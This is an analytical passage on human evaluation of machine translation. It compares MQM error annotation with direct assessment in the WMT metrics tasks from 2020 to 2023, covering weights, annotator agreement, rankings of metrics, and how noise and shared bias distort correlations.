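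Dividing by length can change how segments compare. A 10-token segment and a 40-token segment with one major error each tie at 5 under Google's formula but score 50 and 87.5 under Unbabel's. Long segments have more room for errors, so they tend to do worse under Google's formula. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in the 2020 data. For Chinese to English, translation length correlated with MQM score at 0.439. The ten best metrics in that data correlated at between 0.425 and 0.465, so length alone would have beaten three of them. The effect was weaker for English to German, at 0.223. A metric's segment-level correlation with MQM scores may therefore depend partly on whether its own scores fall as segments get longer.

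### What the weights and the cap assume

To choose the weight for major errors, the Google team fixed the weight for minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. For each value, it repeatedly sampled the annotations at random and checked how stable the ranking of systems was across samples. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

This procedure tests reliability, so it gives no evidence that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar test, with the same limitation, on annotations of how well translations preserved emotion. It compared several sets of weights on two random samples of 5,000 items and found that weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable scores.

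Other users of MQM have chosen different weights. The MQM standard at one stage recommended 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. By 2024 the default was 1, 5 and 25, according to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024). The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), multiplies minor errors by 50, major errors by 150 and critical errors by 1,500, a ratio of 1:3:30.

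In the Google team's English-to-German data, the choice of weights can change which system wins. Doubling the weight of major errors to 10 would hardly change the order of the seven machine systems, because systems with more major errors mostly had more minor ones too. The weight for punctuation matters much more. Punctuation made up 20% of all errors, nearly all of them minor. The best machine system, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, scored 2.02, ahead of OPPO at 2.25 and eTranslation at 2.33, although it lost at least five times as many points for punctuation as either. If minor punctuation errors counted for a full point, as they do in Unbabel's scheme, Tohoku would score about 2.6 and the other two about 2.4. A metric that ranked Tohoku first would then be wrong about both pairs.

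Adding up points also assumes that each error does the same harm whatever surrounds it. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues report that people don't judge long texts this way. One large buyer of translations found that its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. At that rate, a seven-page sample would fail at seven, but the evaluators wanted to fail it after three or four. The proposed explanation is that noticing some errors makes people more alert to others. The evidence comes from practitioners' experience and surveys of quality managers, and it concerns whole documents, so the same may not hold within a segment.

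Google's weights also don't depend on an error's category, except for punctuation and non-translation. A major error counts for five points whether it reverses a medical instruction or puts a name in the wrong format. Lommel and colleagues recommend that users adjust category weights to the text, for example by counting accuracy more heavily in legal documents and style more heavily in marketing. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, warns that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another. The research version keeps the weights fixed so that scores are comparable across many kinds of text, although MQM's developers had wanted to get away from fixed, general-purpose schemes. A hospital that wants to know which metric suits discharge instructions would have to reweight the errors and test the metrics again.

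The five-error cap is meant to keep long segments from dominating the results, but it also means that errors after the fifth don't affect the score. A segment with five major errors, one with ten, and complete gibberish all score 25, so a metric gets no credit for correctly rating the translation with ten errors below the one with five. Such cases were probably rare in the 2020 data, where machine translations averaged about 2.4 points per segment for German and 5.3 for Chinese. The cap matters more for weak systems and longer passages.

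The score also depends on how annotators divide errors into spans. The length of a span doesn't affect the penalty, so a translation loses five points for a badly translated six-word phrase if the annotator marks it as one major error, and ten if the annotator marks two words in it as separate major errors.

### Which faults of DA it corrects

Most features of the Google scheme answer a known weakness of DA as WMT used it:

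| Weakness of DA | Change in the Google scheme | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers overlook subtle errors | Professional translators annotate | Professionals also disagree about errors |
| A reference may mislead the annotator | Annotators work from the source text | Many metrics still depend on a reference |
| A score does not show its reasons | Each error has a span, category and severity | Merits go unrecorded, and all error-free segments tie at 0 |
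| People use the slider differently | Fixed weights turn marks into points | People differ in what they call an error, or a major one |
| Z-scores depend on which systems an annotator saw | Each annotator sees all ten versions of a document, and nobody calculates z-scores | Individual strictness still affects segment scores |
| Systems receive scores on different documents | All systems receive scores on the same segments | The sample of documents may be small |

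Differences in strictness between annotators remain a considerable problem. The six Chinese-to-English annotators had similar workloads, but their average scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. Because each annotated every system, a strict annotator lowered all the systems' results together. For English to Russian in 2021, Freitag and colleagues had only one annotator, so the gold scores reflect all of that person's habits.

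The scheme changed several things at once, so improvements credited to marking errors may come from using professional translators. The Google team also had six other professional translators rate the same translations on the 0-to-6 SQM scale, without marking errors. Their system ranking mostly agreed with MQM's, and both groups placed every human translation above every machine translation. One of the German human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing reference. WMT's DA scores ranked it last of the ten, but both groups of professionals ranked it third. So hiring professionals may be enough to correct the largest errors in DA's rankings.

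The team concluded that professional SQM ratings were sufficient for a competition like WMT, but that MQM was needed to separate systems of similar quality. As an example, it cited two Chinese-to-English systems, Tencent and DiDi, which were only 0.04 apart on SQM but further apart on MQM, at 5.19 and 5.48. The two scales differ, so these gaps are not directly comparable. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is 29% on SQM and 35% on MQM, a small improvement. For single segments, the two schemes agreed only moderately, with a tau of about 0.5. The choice of scheme therefore matters for segment scores, but this result does not show which scheme is more accurate.

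### How many ratings a ranking needs

Saldías and colleagues describe MQM as more accurate than crowd ratings but potentially much slower and more expensive. *Experts, Errors, and Context* summarises guidelines for MQM research that estimate the cost at about one dollar per segment with three annotators, though this varies widely. At that rate, annotating the 20,000 translated segments in the Chinese-to-English data would cost about $20,000.

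The Google team used simulations to see how far it could cut the number of ratings. It generated smaller sets of ratings with the same statistical properties as the real ones, ranked the systems on each set, and compared each ranking with the one from the full data. To reach an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9, it needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. With ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order.

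Chinese to English probably needed more ratings because its systems were closer together relative to the number of errors they made. Its eight machine systems scored between 5.03 and 5.85, while the seven for English to German scored between 2.02 and 2.99. The required number therefore depends on the systems as well as the scheme. The simulation also uses the full data as the truth, so 951 ratings are enough to reproduce what these six annotators would have found, but other annotators might have ranked the systems differently.

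With 900 ratings per system, the ranking was more accurate when annotators rated three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they rated more sentences from fewer documents. Sentences from one document tend to be similarly easy or hard, so each further one adds less information. It also helped to rate all systems on the same sentences.

Saldías and colleagues added a correction based on metrics, which can easily score the whole test set. If the metrics rate the sampled segments higher than the rest, the sample was probably easy, and the correction shifts the estimated human score slightly toward lower quality. Combining this correction with sampling from every document in proportion to its length reduced the average error in a system's estimated score from 0.290 to 0.224 points for Chinese to English, and from 0.171 to 0.147 for English to German. These errors are averaged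 over many samples, so plain random sampling may still do better in any single case.

WMT's 2021 gold scores used fewer ratings than were needed in the simulations. Each system had one rating for each of 527 news segments in German and 650 in Chinese. The simulations used different systems, so their thresholds of 951 for German and 3,720 for Chinese don't apply exactly, but the shortfall for Chinese is large. Some of the system differences that metrics had to reproduce were probably due to chance.

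MQM's developers Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues argue against using its scores for single segments at all, because people disagree too much about individual errors for a sentence-level score to be meaningful. They cite earlier work in which scores became steady only above about 200 sentences. They are concerned with judging the quality of a particular text, whereas a test of metrics pools thousands of segments, so random errors in the gold scores reduce every metric's correlation but can still leave a good metric ahead of a bad one. The same scores are much weaker evidence that a metric is right about any one sentence.

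## The same metrics tested against direct assessment and MQM

To measure how much a metric's ranking depends on the annotation scheme, researchers need to keep the translations and metrics fixed and change only the human scores. *Experts, Errors, and Context* comes close to this for the WMT 2020 competition, and the reports on WMT's 2021, 2022 and 2023 metrics tasks contain further comparisons.

### Four sets of scores for the same translations

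The Google team evaluated ten translations of each test set. Machines produced seven of them for English to German and eight for Chinese to English. WMT had already collected DA scores, and the team added MQM annotations and two sets of SQM ratings, one from crowd workers and one from professionals.

| Scores | Annotators | Text they compared the output with | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
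| DA, English to German | Researchers and translators | Source | 0.47 |
| DA, Chinese to English | Crowd workers | Reference | 0.86 |
| Crowd SQM | Crowd workers | Source | 1 (German: 1 or 3) |
| Professional SQM | Six professional translators | Source | 3 |
| MQM | Six other professional translators | Source | 3 |

The paper's preprint and published version give different numbers of German crowd ratings. DA averages less than one rating per segment because WMT scored only some of each system's documents and discarded ratings from annotators who failed its checks.

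DA and MQM ranked the human translations differently, as well as the machine ones. For English to German, DA ranked two machine systems above the human translation that MQM ranked second. For Chinese to English, DA covered only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, while MQM ranked it above all eight machine systems.

The study reports a negative correlation between DA and MQM for Chinese to English, but this comes from that one human translation, for which the two schemes gave opposite results on whether it was better than the machine translations. Pearson's r, calculated from the published averages, is 0.28 for the eight machine systems and −0.69 with the human translation included.

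### The metrics re-ranked

The team then took the metrics from WMT's 2020 competition and correlated their scores with both sets of gold scores. The ranking of metrics changed completely, and correlations were mostly higher under MQM. These are the averages over metrics:

| Statistic | German, DA | German, MQM | Chinese, DA | Chinese, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, machine systems | 0.539 | 0.883 | 0.318 | 0.551 |
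| Kendall, machine systems | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| Kendall, machine systems, baseline metrics only | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| Kendall, machine systems and human translations | 0.387 | 0.123 | 0.426 | 0.159 |
| Kendall, segments | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.298 |

The system-level figures come from only seven systems, which form 21 pairs, so reversing a metric's ranking of one pair changes Kendall's tau by almost 0.1. The average p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance) was 0.02 for the German Pearson correlations under MQM, but 0.21 for the Chinese ones. The rise from 0.318 to 0.551 for Chinese therefore comes from correlations that were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

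The segment-level correlations are all statistically significant because they use far more data, and they also favour MQM. But for DA, the team followed WMT's practice of ignoring pairs of translations whose raw scores differed by less than 25 points, because single DA scores are so noisy. For MQM, it counted every difference, however small. Close pairs are usually harder to order correctly, so including them probably lowered the MQM correlations.

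Metrics that measure more than surface similarity did somewhat better under MQM, but not consistently. The simple character-matching metric chrF reached a tau of about 0.8 for German, so it ordered roughly 19 of the 21 pairs the same way MQM did.

### Where the metrics agreed better with DA

Two rows of the table contain results that favour DA. The first is for the baseline metrics (two versions of BLEU, two of chrF, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference). For Chinese to English, their average tau was 0.514 under DA and 0.343 under MQM.

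All five of these metrics reward an output for sharing words or characters with the reference. The DA annotators for this language pair were crowd workers who also compared the output with a reference. The result is consistent with Fomicheva and Specia's argument that annotators reward resemblance to the reference. For English to German, where the DA annotators worked from the source, the baseline metrics, like the others, agreed better with MQM than with DA. Five closely related metrics and eight systems are too few to settle the question, but the same pattern appears on a larger scale in the WMT data from 2022.

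Adding two human translations to the seven German machine systems lowered the average tau from 0.637 to 0.123 under MQM, but only from 0.436 to 0.387 under DA. MQM clearly ranked the human translations above the machine ones, and the metrics did not.

For Chinese to English, adding one human translation moved the averages in opposite directions, down from 0.443 to 0.159 under MQM and up from 0.309 to 0.426 under DA. One can work out how the metrics treated this translation. Tau multiplied by the number of pairs gives the surplus of concordant pairs over discordant ones. The eight machine systems form 28 pairs, and the human translation adds eight more:

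Under MQM: 0.159 × 36 − 0.443 × 28 ≈ −6.7

Under DA: 0.426 × 36 − 0.309 × 28 ≈ +6.7

A surplus of −6.7 over eight new pairs means that, by MQM's standard, the average metric got about seven of them wrong by scoring the human translation below the machine system. The crowd workers had scored the human translation below all eight systems, so the same seven choices counted as correct under DA. A developer with only the DA scores would have concluded that metrics handle human translations well. If the professionals were right about the human translation, the MQM scores show a serious weakness in the same metrics.

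### Error marking, skill or the number of ratings

MQM differed from WMT's DA in several ways at once. The two sets of SQM ratings help to separate these differences, because the crowd and the professionals used the same scale, saw the same source text and marked no errors. The table gives Kendall's tau between each set of scores and MQM, calculated from the published averages for the machine systems alone:

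| Scores compared with MQM | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Crowd SQM | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Professional SQM | 0.90 | 0.96 |

For German, DA ranked seven of the 21 system pairs in the opposite order from MQM, so τ = (14 − 7) ÷ 21 = 0.33. Four of those seven reversals involve eTranslation, which was third of the seven machine systems under MQM and last under DA. Without it, DA's τ rises to 0.60. Crowd SQM reversed two pairs and professional SQM reversed one. For Chinese, professional SQM matched MQM's order except for one tie.

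The professionals' results suggest that marking errors made little difference to the order of the systems. However, MQM and the professionals' SQM ratings are not fully independent. The published version of *Experts, Errors, and Context* notes that the chosen MQM weights had the added advantage of matching the professionals' SQM ranking. The German rankings would not have matched if minor punctuation errors had counted in full.

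The importance of skill seems to depend on the language pair. For Chinese, crowd workers using SQM barely agreed with MQM, while professionals using SQM agreed almost perfectly. For German, crowd workers using SQM agreed with MQM nearly as well as the professionals did, and much better than WMT's researchers and translators did using DA. So a lack of skill cannot be the main reason for DA's poor result in German.

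The number of ratings is a more likely reason. At 0.47 ratings per segment, each German system had about 670 DA ratings for the 1,418 segments, while professional SQM and MQM each had more than 4,200. For Chinese, each system had about 1,700 DA ratings, compared with about 6,000 each for professional SQM and MQM. DA therefore had fewer ratings than even MQM needed in the Google team's simulations. WMT had also scored different documents for different systems, which is another source of error.

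*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) tests a scheme where annotators start from errors suggested by a program. It points out that even a noisy scheme finds the true order of systems if the evaluation is large enough. In its tests, one scheme needed about 2,500 annotations to reach the accuracy that a better one reached with 2,000. But more ratings help only against random errors, so they would not correct a consistent preference among crowd workers for literal translations.

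*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) explains how a metric can order two systems more reliably than human ratings can. In the paper's model, the average of a few human ratings is unbiased but varies a lot from sample to sample, while a metric's average is biased but varies little. When two systems are close in quality and ratings are few, the human average can therefore rank the wrong system higher more often than the metric does. The paper mentions a case from WMT 2020 in which most metrics disagreed with the first human scores for a pair of systems but agreed with a second round of human evaluation.

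Random noise in DA explained little of the disagreement in their own data, which covered 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. BERTScore contradicted the DA scores on 10.2% of these pairs, and it would still have been wrong on 8.6% if both the DA ratings and the test set had been unlimited. Noise probably mattered more in the Google study, which concentrated on strong systems with similar scores. The 8.6% figure is based on treating the average of unlimited DA ratings as the truth, so if annotators shared a mistaken preference, a metric without that preference would count as wrong.

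Later evidence is more favourable to error marking. *Error Span Annotation* compared annotation schemes on WMT's 2023 data by how often they ranked pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's MQM scores. A repeat of MQM with professional annotators agreed on 94.9% of pairs, as did a scheme in which bilingual speakers and translators marked errors and then gave an overall score. WMT's DA+SQM scores, for which annotators marked no errors, agreed clearly less well. This suggests that marking errors helps people who are not trained in MQM, although the comparison may favour schemes with error marking because MQM scores are also based on marked errors.

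None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of error marking. Doing so would require the same professionals to score the same segments the same number of times with both a DA slider and MQM.

### DA scored as a metric

When WMT's metrics task switched to MQM in 2021, the separate translation task still produced DA scores for many of the same systems. Freitag and colleagues entered these DA scores in the comparison as if they came from a metric, and calculated their system-level Pearson correlation with MQM:

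| | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, machine systems only | 0.485 | 0.959 | 0.724 |
| DA's place in the list | 17th of 19 | 5th of 17 | 3rd of 20 |
| BERTScore, machine systems only | 0.902 | 0.926 | 0.673 |
| DA, with a human translation added | 0.347 | 0.950 | 0.729 |
| DA's place in the list | 6th | 1st | 3rd |
| BERTScore, with a human translation added | 0.097 | −0.177 | −0.224 |

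For German, DA did worse than nearly every metric, including BLEU at 0.850. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the best metrics were already more reliable than non-expert human evaluation. The other two language pairs do not support this broad conclusion, since DA was among the best five in both. The Chinese result is especially surprising because it comes from crowd workers who were given a reference, a combination that had done badly in 2020.

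The 0.959 for Russian is also less impressive than it looks, because a high correlation is easier to reach when systems differ widely in quality. The nine Russian systems ranged from 79.3 to 92.7 points out of 100 on Unbabel's MQM scale, and 12 of the 16 metrics also scored above 0.9. Kendall's tau between DA and MQM, calculated from the published averages, is 0.61 for Russian, 0.50 for Chinese and 0.21 for German. For Russian, DA matched MQM on the best and worst systems but ranked several in the middle differently.

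DA did better relative to the metrics when the list included a human translation. BERTScore ranked the added translation so low that BERTScore's correlation fell close to zero or below. DA also underrated human translations, but less severely. In 2021, DA was therefore more reliable than most metrics for comparing machine systems with human translators.

In the same report, two sets of MQM scores for German agreed only weakly with each other, which puts DA's poor German result in perspective. Google's translators and an annotator from Unbabel both scored part of a set of German translations of TED talks, and their segment scores correlated at only 0.212. Freitag and colleagues describe the two rankings of systems as fairly consistent, because both put the human translation first and the same two machine systems next. But tau for the ten machine systems, calculated from the published averages,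 is only 0.20. Unbabel's annotator put one system last that Google's translators had put third among the machines.

Two versions of MQM thus agreed about German machine translation systems no better than DA and MQM did. The comparison is rough because the texts were different and TED talks are hard to annotate, but it shows that a low correlation with one set of MQM scores is weak evidence against DA in particular. The ranking of metrics changed less than the ranking of systems. When Freitag and colleagues ranked the metrics by segment-level correlation with each version of MQM, no metric moved by more than three places.

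### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 WMT used source-based DA+SQM, with mostly professional annotators, for everything except translation into English. There it kept reference-based DA with crowd workers, and discarded 63% of their annotations after quality checks. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, tested the metrics against both schemes by pairwise accuracy (the share of system pairs put in the right order):

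| Metric | DA+SQM, source-based (place) | DA, reference-based (place) |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | 0.862 (1) | 0.620 (11) |
| COMET-22 | 0.842 (3) | 0.626 (9) |
| BERTScore | 0.764 (12) | 0.666 (2) |
| chrF | 0.762 (13) | 0.666 (2) |
| spBLEU | 0.748 (15) | 0.669 (1) |
| BLEU | 0.707 (17) | 0.653 (4) |

spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts pieces of words, came first under reference-based DA and fifteenth under DA+SQM, while MetricX XXL, a large trained metric, went from eleventh to first. WMT's main ranking for that year, which used MQM, also put MetricX XXL first and BLEU second to last. Source-based DA+SQM therefore led to much the same conclusions about metrics as MQM, even though DA+SQM annotators marked no errors.

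Freitag and colleagues suggested that crowd workers had an incentive to compare the surface of the translation and the reference quickly, without understanding them, and advised against reference-based DA. The two columns also cover different languages and systems, so the annotation scheme may not explain the whole reversal. Reference-based DA also hardly separated the metrics. They ordered between 0.568 and 0.669 of the pairs correctly, and random guessing would get half right. spBLEU's lead over MetricX XXL amounts to about 16 of 329 pairs, while under DA+SQM, MetricX XXL led by about 64 of 564.

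In 2023 WMT stopped using both crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and reference-based scores. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, compared MQM results for three translation directions with DA+SQM results for eight. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to mark errors, came first under both. Trained metrics again did better than BLEU and chrF under both. But the order of the leading metrics changed:

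| Metric | Place under MQM | Place under DA+SQM | Accuracy under MQM | Accuracy under DA+SQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 1 | 1 | 94.4% | 89.9% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 2 | 10 | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| MetricX-23 | 3 | 11 | 90.8% | 86.3% |
| CometKiwi | 5 | 3 | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| COMET | 6 | 2 | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| BLEURT-20 | 7 | 6 | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| BLEU | 20 | 22 | 81.5% | 77.0% |

XCOMET-Ensemble, the official winner of the 2023 competition, fell from second place under MQM to tenth under DA+SQM, while the older COMET rose from sixth to second. Second and tenth place under DA+SQM are only two percentage points apart, or about 16 of 793 pairs, so the drop is smaller than it looks. Different languages may account for part of the change, because the two sets of results share only two translation directions, English to German and Chinese to English.

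Freitag and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble and MetricX-23 did considerably worse in nearly all the DA+SQM languages, but could not find a pattern behind the drop. Training data may have played a part, since COMET, CometKiwi and BLEURT-20 were all trained on earlier DA scores and did relatively better when DA+SQM scores were the gold standard. Freitag and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some other metrics also rose.

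Over the two years, trained metrics outperformed simple overlap metrics under both MQM and source-based DA+SQM. But a developer choosing between two good trained metrics, COMET and XCOMET-Ensemble, could reasonably have preferred either one, depending on which human scores they consulted.

### Agreement with metrics as an argument for MQM

The 2021 report gives three reasons for replacing DA with MQM: DA is unreliable for strong systems, ranks human translations below machine ones, and "correlates poorly with metrics". The report adds that MQM generally correlates much better with metrics. The 2022 report repeats the argument.

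The argument from metrics is circular on its own. WMT uses gold scores to judge metrics. If it also preferred the gold scores that agree best with metrics, a mistake shared by people and metrics would make both look better. For example, crowd workers who rewarded overlap with the reference would agree well with BLEU. By this standard, the crowd's Chinese scores from 2020 would be better than MQM, because their agreement with the baseline metrics was 0.514, against 0.343 for MQM. DA would also be better at the system level when the 2020 test included human translations, and for English to Russian in 2021, where the metrics correlated somewhat better with DA.

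*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) gives an example that involves no crowd workers. It finds that WMT's standard meta-evaluation favours metrics that attend more to adequacy than to fluency. Under the standard test, a large version of CometKiwi consistently beat the study's own version of MetricX, but MetricX came out ahead when the study added artificial systems to balance adequacy and fluency. Each metric did well when the test's balance between the two qualities matched its own. The 2020 MQM scores had a similar emphasis, since counting only accuracy errors would give almost the same ranking of systems as the full score. Some of the agreement between metrics and MQM may come from this shared emphasis.

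Random errors in human scores lower their correlation with any metric, so if many different metrics agree better with one set of scores, that set may contain less noise. The 2020 evidence carries some weight because the metrics competed before the Google team made its annotations, so none could have been trained on them. From 2021 WMT encouraged developers to train their metrics on those annotations, and later agreement with MQM is partly a result of that training. Even in 2020, though, the better agreement could come from the metrics and MQM favoring the same kinds of translation, as well as from less noise. The case for MQM therefore needs evidence that does not involve metrics.

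Agreement between annotators is one such piece of evidence. The Google team sorted MQM scores into seven bands to make them comparable with the seven-point SQM scale. Pairs of annotators then agreed at 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese under MQM, compared with 0.304 and 0.169 for professionals using SQM. But these figures depend on the bands. German machine translations averaged about 2.4 points, so most scores fell into the lowest two bands, which makes agreement easier. Agreement also doesn't show that annotators are measuring the right thing. MQM found about twice as many statistically significant differences between systems as DA did, partly because it had more ratings.

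A second argument rests on the annotators' training. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined Microsoft's claim that its Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites earlier work in which bilingual annotators gave more reliable results by working from the source text. These findings support hiring professionals and showing them the source, but they do not show that the professionals should mark errors instead of giving a score.

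The third argument is that a sound scheme should rank good human translations above machine ones. MQM did this for every human translation in the 2020 study, but DA did not. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) gives some reason to distrust WMT's older scores. Toral found three weaknesses in WMT's 2019 evaluation: annotators saw too little context, lacked translation skill, and in some cases relied on a reference. When he repeated the evaluation with changes to all three, only one of the claims that a machine had matched or beaten human translators held up, the one for English to German.

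But MQM has also sometimes ranked human translations below machine ones. In 2021 it ranked one German reference below two machine systems and a reference for Chinese TED talks last. In 2023 it ranked a Chinese-to-English reference twelfth of 16. Each time, the organisers checked the reference and blamed its errors, whereas they treated low rankings of human translations under DA as a fault in DA. Because they checked the references, this is more than a double standard, but it also means they do not accept the rule that people always translate better. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the rule, as it finds that machine translations now surpass the human reference in accuracy. Even where the rule holds, it is little help in ranking the machine systems against each other, which is what most metric users want to do.

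The organisers could make those checks because MQM annotators mark specific errors, whereas a DA score doesn't show what the annotator objected to. When the reference for the Chinese TED talks came last under MQM, with an average of more than one major error per segment, the organisers looked at a sample of the marked errors and agreed that they were real. They then commissioned a new translation, which ranked above every machine system under MQM. No metric had ordered more than half of the system pairs correctly with the old reference, and the average across metrics rose from 0.42 to 0.64 with the new one.

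## Noise and bias in the human scores

Collecting more scores reduces random errors, such as the oversights of a tired annotator, but not bias, meaning a preference that all the annotators share. Random errors make a ranking of metrics uncertain, while bias can place a worse metric above a better one.

### Random errors shrink correlations

Suppose two comparable groups of annotators score the same translations. If their errors are random and independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability of either set. It is 1 if the scores contain no random error and 0 if they contain nothing else. A formula from psychological testing gives the effect of random error on a correlation, which statisticians call attenuation:

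observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the gold scores)

The true correlation is the one the metric would have with gold scores averaged over infinitely many repetitions of the annotation. Most metrics always give the same text the same score, so their reliability is 1 and only the reliability of the gold scores matters.

If two metrics have true correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 and the human scores have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlations are 0.45 and 0.40, because noise multiplies each correlation by the square root of the reliability, 0.5. The better metric's lead falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the chance error grows. With 400 translations, the standard error of a correlation r (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly (1 − r²) ÷ √400, which is 0.01 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.04 for one of 0.45. The lead of 0.05 is therefore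 hardly larger than the chance error in either observed correlation, although testing both metrics on the same translations helps, because they share part of that error.

Even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only 0.50 with these gold scores. Wei and Jia point out that researchers do not know the highest correlation a metric could achieve with a given set of human scores. In their data on pairs of systems, a predictor that always ranked both systems correctly would still have disagreed with the DA scores on about 5% of pairs. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor metric or from noisy gold scores. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.45 for one language pair and 0.60 for another does not show that a metric works better for the second.

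Averaging several independent ratings of each translation makes the scores more reliable. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Averaging three ratings raises reliability from 0.25 to 0.50, and averaging nine raises it to 0.75. With nine ratings, the two metrics would correlate with the gold scores at 0.78 and 0.69, close to the true correlations.

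### A shared bias can reverse the order

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the gold scores have nothing to do with the metric. If a metric and the annotators make the same mistake, their correlation goes up. Let Q be the quality of a translation, B a bias such as resemblance to the reference, and E random noise. All three are independent and vary equally, with a variance of 1. The annotators' scores are Q + B. Metric 1 measures quality with some noise, and metric 2 has the annotators' bias in a stronger form:

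| | Correlation with the gold scores, Q + B | Correlation with quality, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1: Q + E | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Metric 2: Q + 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Each correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by the square root of the product of their variances. Only the parts that the two scores share contribute to the covariance. Metric 2 shares Q and B with the gold scores, so the covariance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Metric 2 has a variance of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 and the gold scores have a variance of 2, so the correlation is 2.5 ÷ √(3.25 × 2) = 0.98. Metric 1 shares only Q with the gold scores, so its correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.50.

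In this example, metric 2 correlates much more strongly with the gold scores, but metric 1 is the better guide to quality. More annotation would not reveal the problem, because the gold scores contain no random error. A second group of annotators with the same bias would reproduce them exactly, so their reliability would be 1.

The same result can occur when the annotators' bias is much smaller. If the gold scores are Q + 0.2B, they correlate with quality at 0.98, but Metric 2 still has the higher correlation with them, 0.71 to 0.69, because its own bias is so strong.

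A bias in the gold scores can reverse the order of two metrics only if one metric shares the bias more than the other. If both metrics reflect quality and the bias equally and differ only in their noise, the less noisy one correlates better with both the gold scores and quality. Comparing two versions of one metric is therefore probably safer than comparing metrics of different kinds, such as BLEU and a trained metric.

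### What two high correlations guarantee

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.8 with the gold scores, and the gold scores correlate at 0.8 with quality. It is tempting to conclude that the metric must correlate fairly well with quality too. If a and b are the two known correlations, the third can be as low as:

a × b − √[(1 − a²) × (1 − b²)]

If two of the three pairwise correlations among three variables are 0.8, the third is at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and at most 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Two correlations of 0.7 do not guarantee that the third is positive, while two of 0.95 guarantee that it is at least about 0.8.

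The metric's true correlation with quality can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1, depending on the kind of error in the gold scores. If the error is purely random, the attenuation formula applies, and the true correlation is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. If the metric exaggerates the annotators' bias, the correlation can fall to the minimum, as it does for Metric 2. Its correlation with quality is 0.55, the lowest value possible given its correlation of 0.98 with the gold scores and their correlation of 0.71 with quality.

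Nobody can calculate this minimum for a real metric, because there is no direct measurement of quality to compare the gold scores with. Researchers can only measure how much annotators agree and look for habits they share.

### How far annotators agree

Google's and Unbabel's MQM scores for the German TED talks from 2021 correlated at only 0.212. Freitag and colleagues also compared the two sets of error marks word by word. Agreement on whether a word belonged to an error had a kappa of 0.165, and only 0.20 on segments where both sides had marked an error. Google's translators marked no errors in 59.5% of the segments, and Unbabel's annotator marked none in 46.9%.

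The differences between the two companies' guidelines probably explain little of this, because Google's translators also disagreed with each other. Several systems produced identical translations of some segments, so more than one of these translators annotated the same text, and their average kappa with each other was 0.21. An independent German speaker who looked at the worst disagreements attributed them to the material, since a talk cut into segments can be ambiguous even in English.

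If 0.212 is roughly the reliability of these segment scores, a perfect metric would correlate with them at about 0.46. Chance affects system averages less. If it typically moves a segment's score by 3 points, it moves an average over roughly 500 segments, as here, by only about 0.13 (3 ÷ √500). On Google's scale, the two machine systems that both sets of annotations preferred were almost 0.3 points ahead of the others. The next six were only 0.03 to 0.12 points apart, so chance could account for much of the disagreement about their order.

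Random error would also explain why the ranking of metrics hardly changed between the two sets of scores, because it shrinks every metric's correlation by the same factor. A bias shared by both sets of annotators would explain it too, so the stable ranking is not evidence that the order is right.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* gives newer figures, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also accounts for how far apart two scores are. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. The alpha for MQM scores from WMT 2023 was well below this for both English to German and Chinese to English. The researchers concede that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

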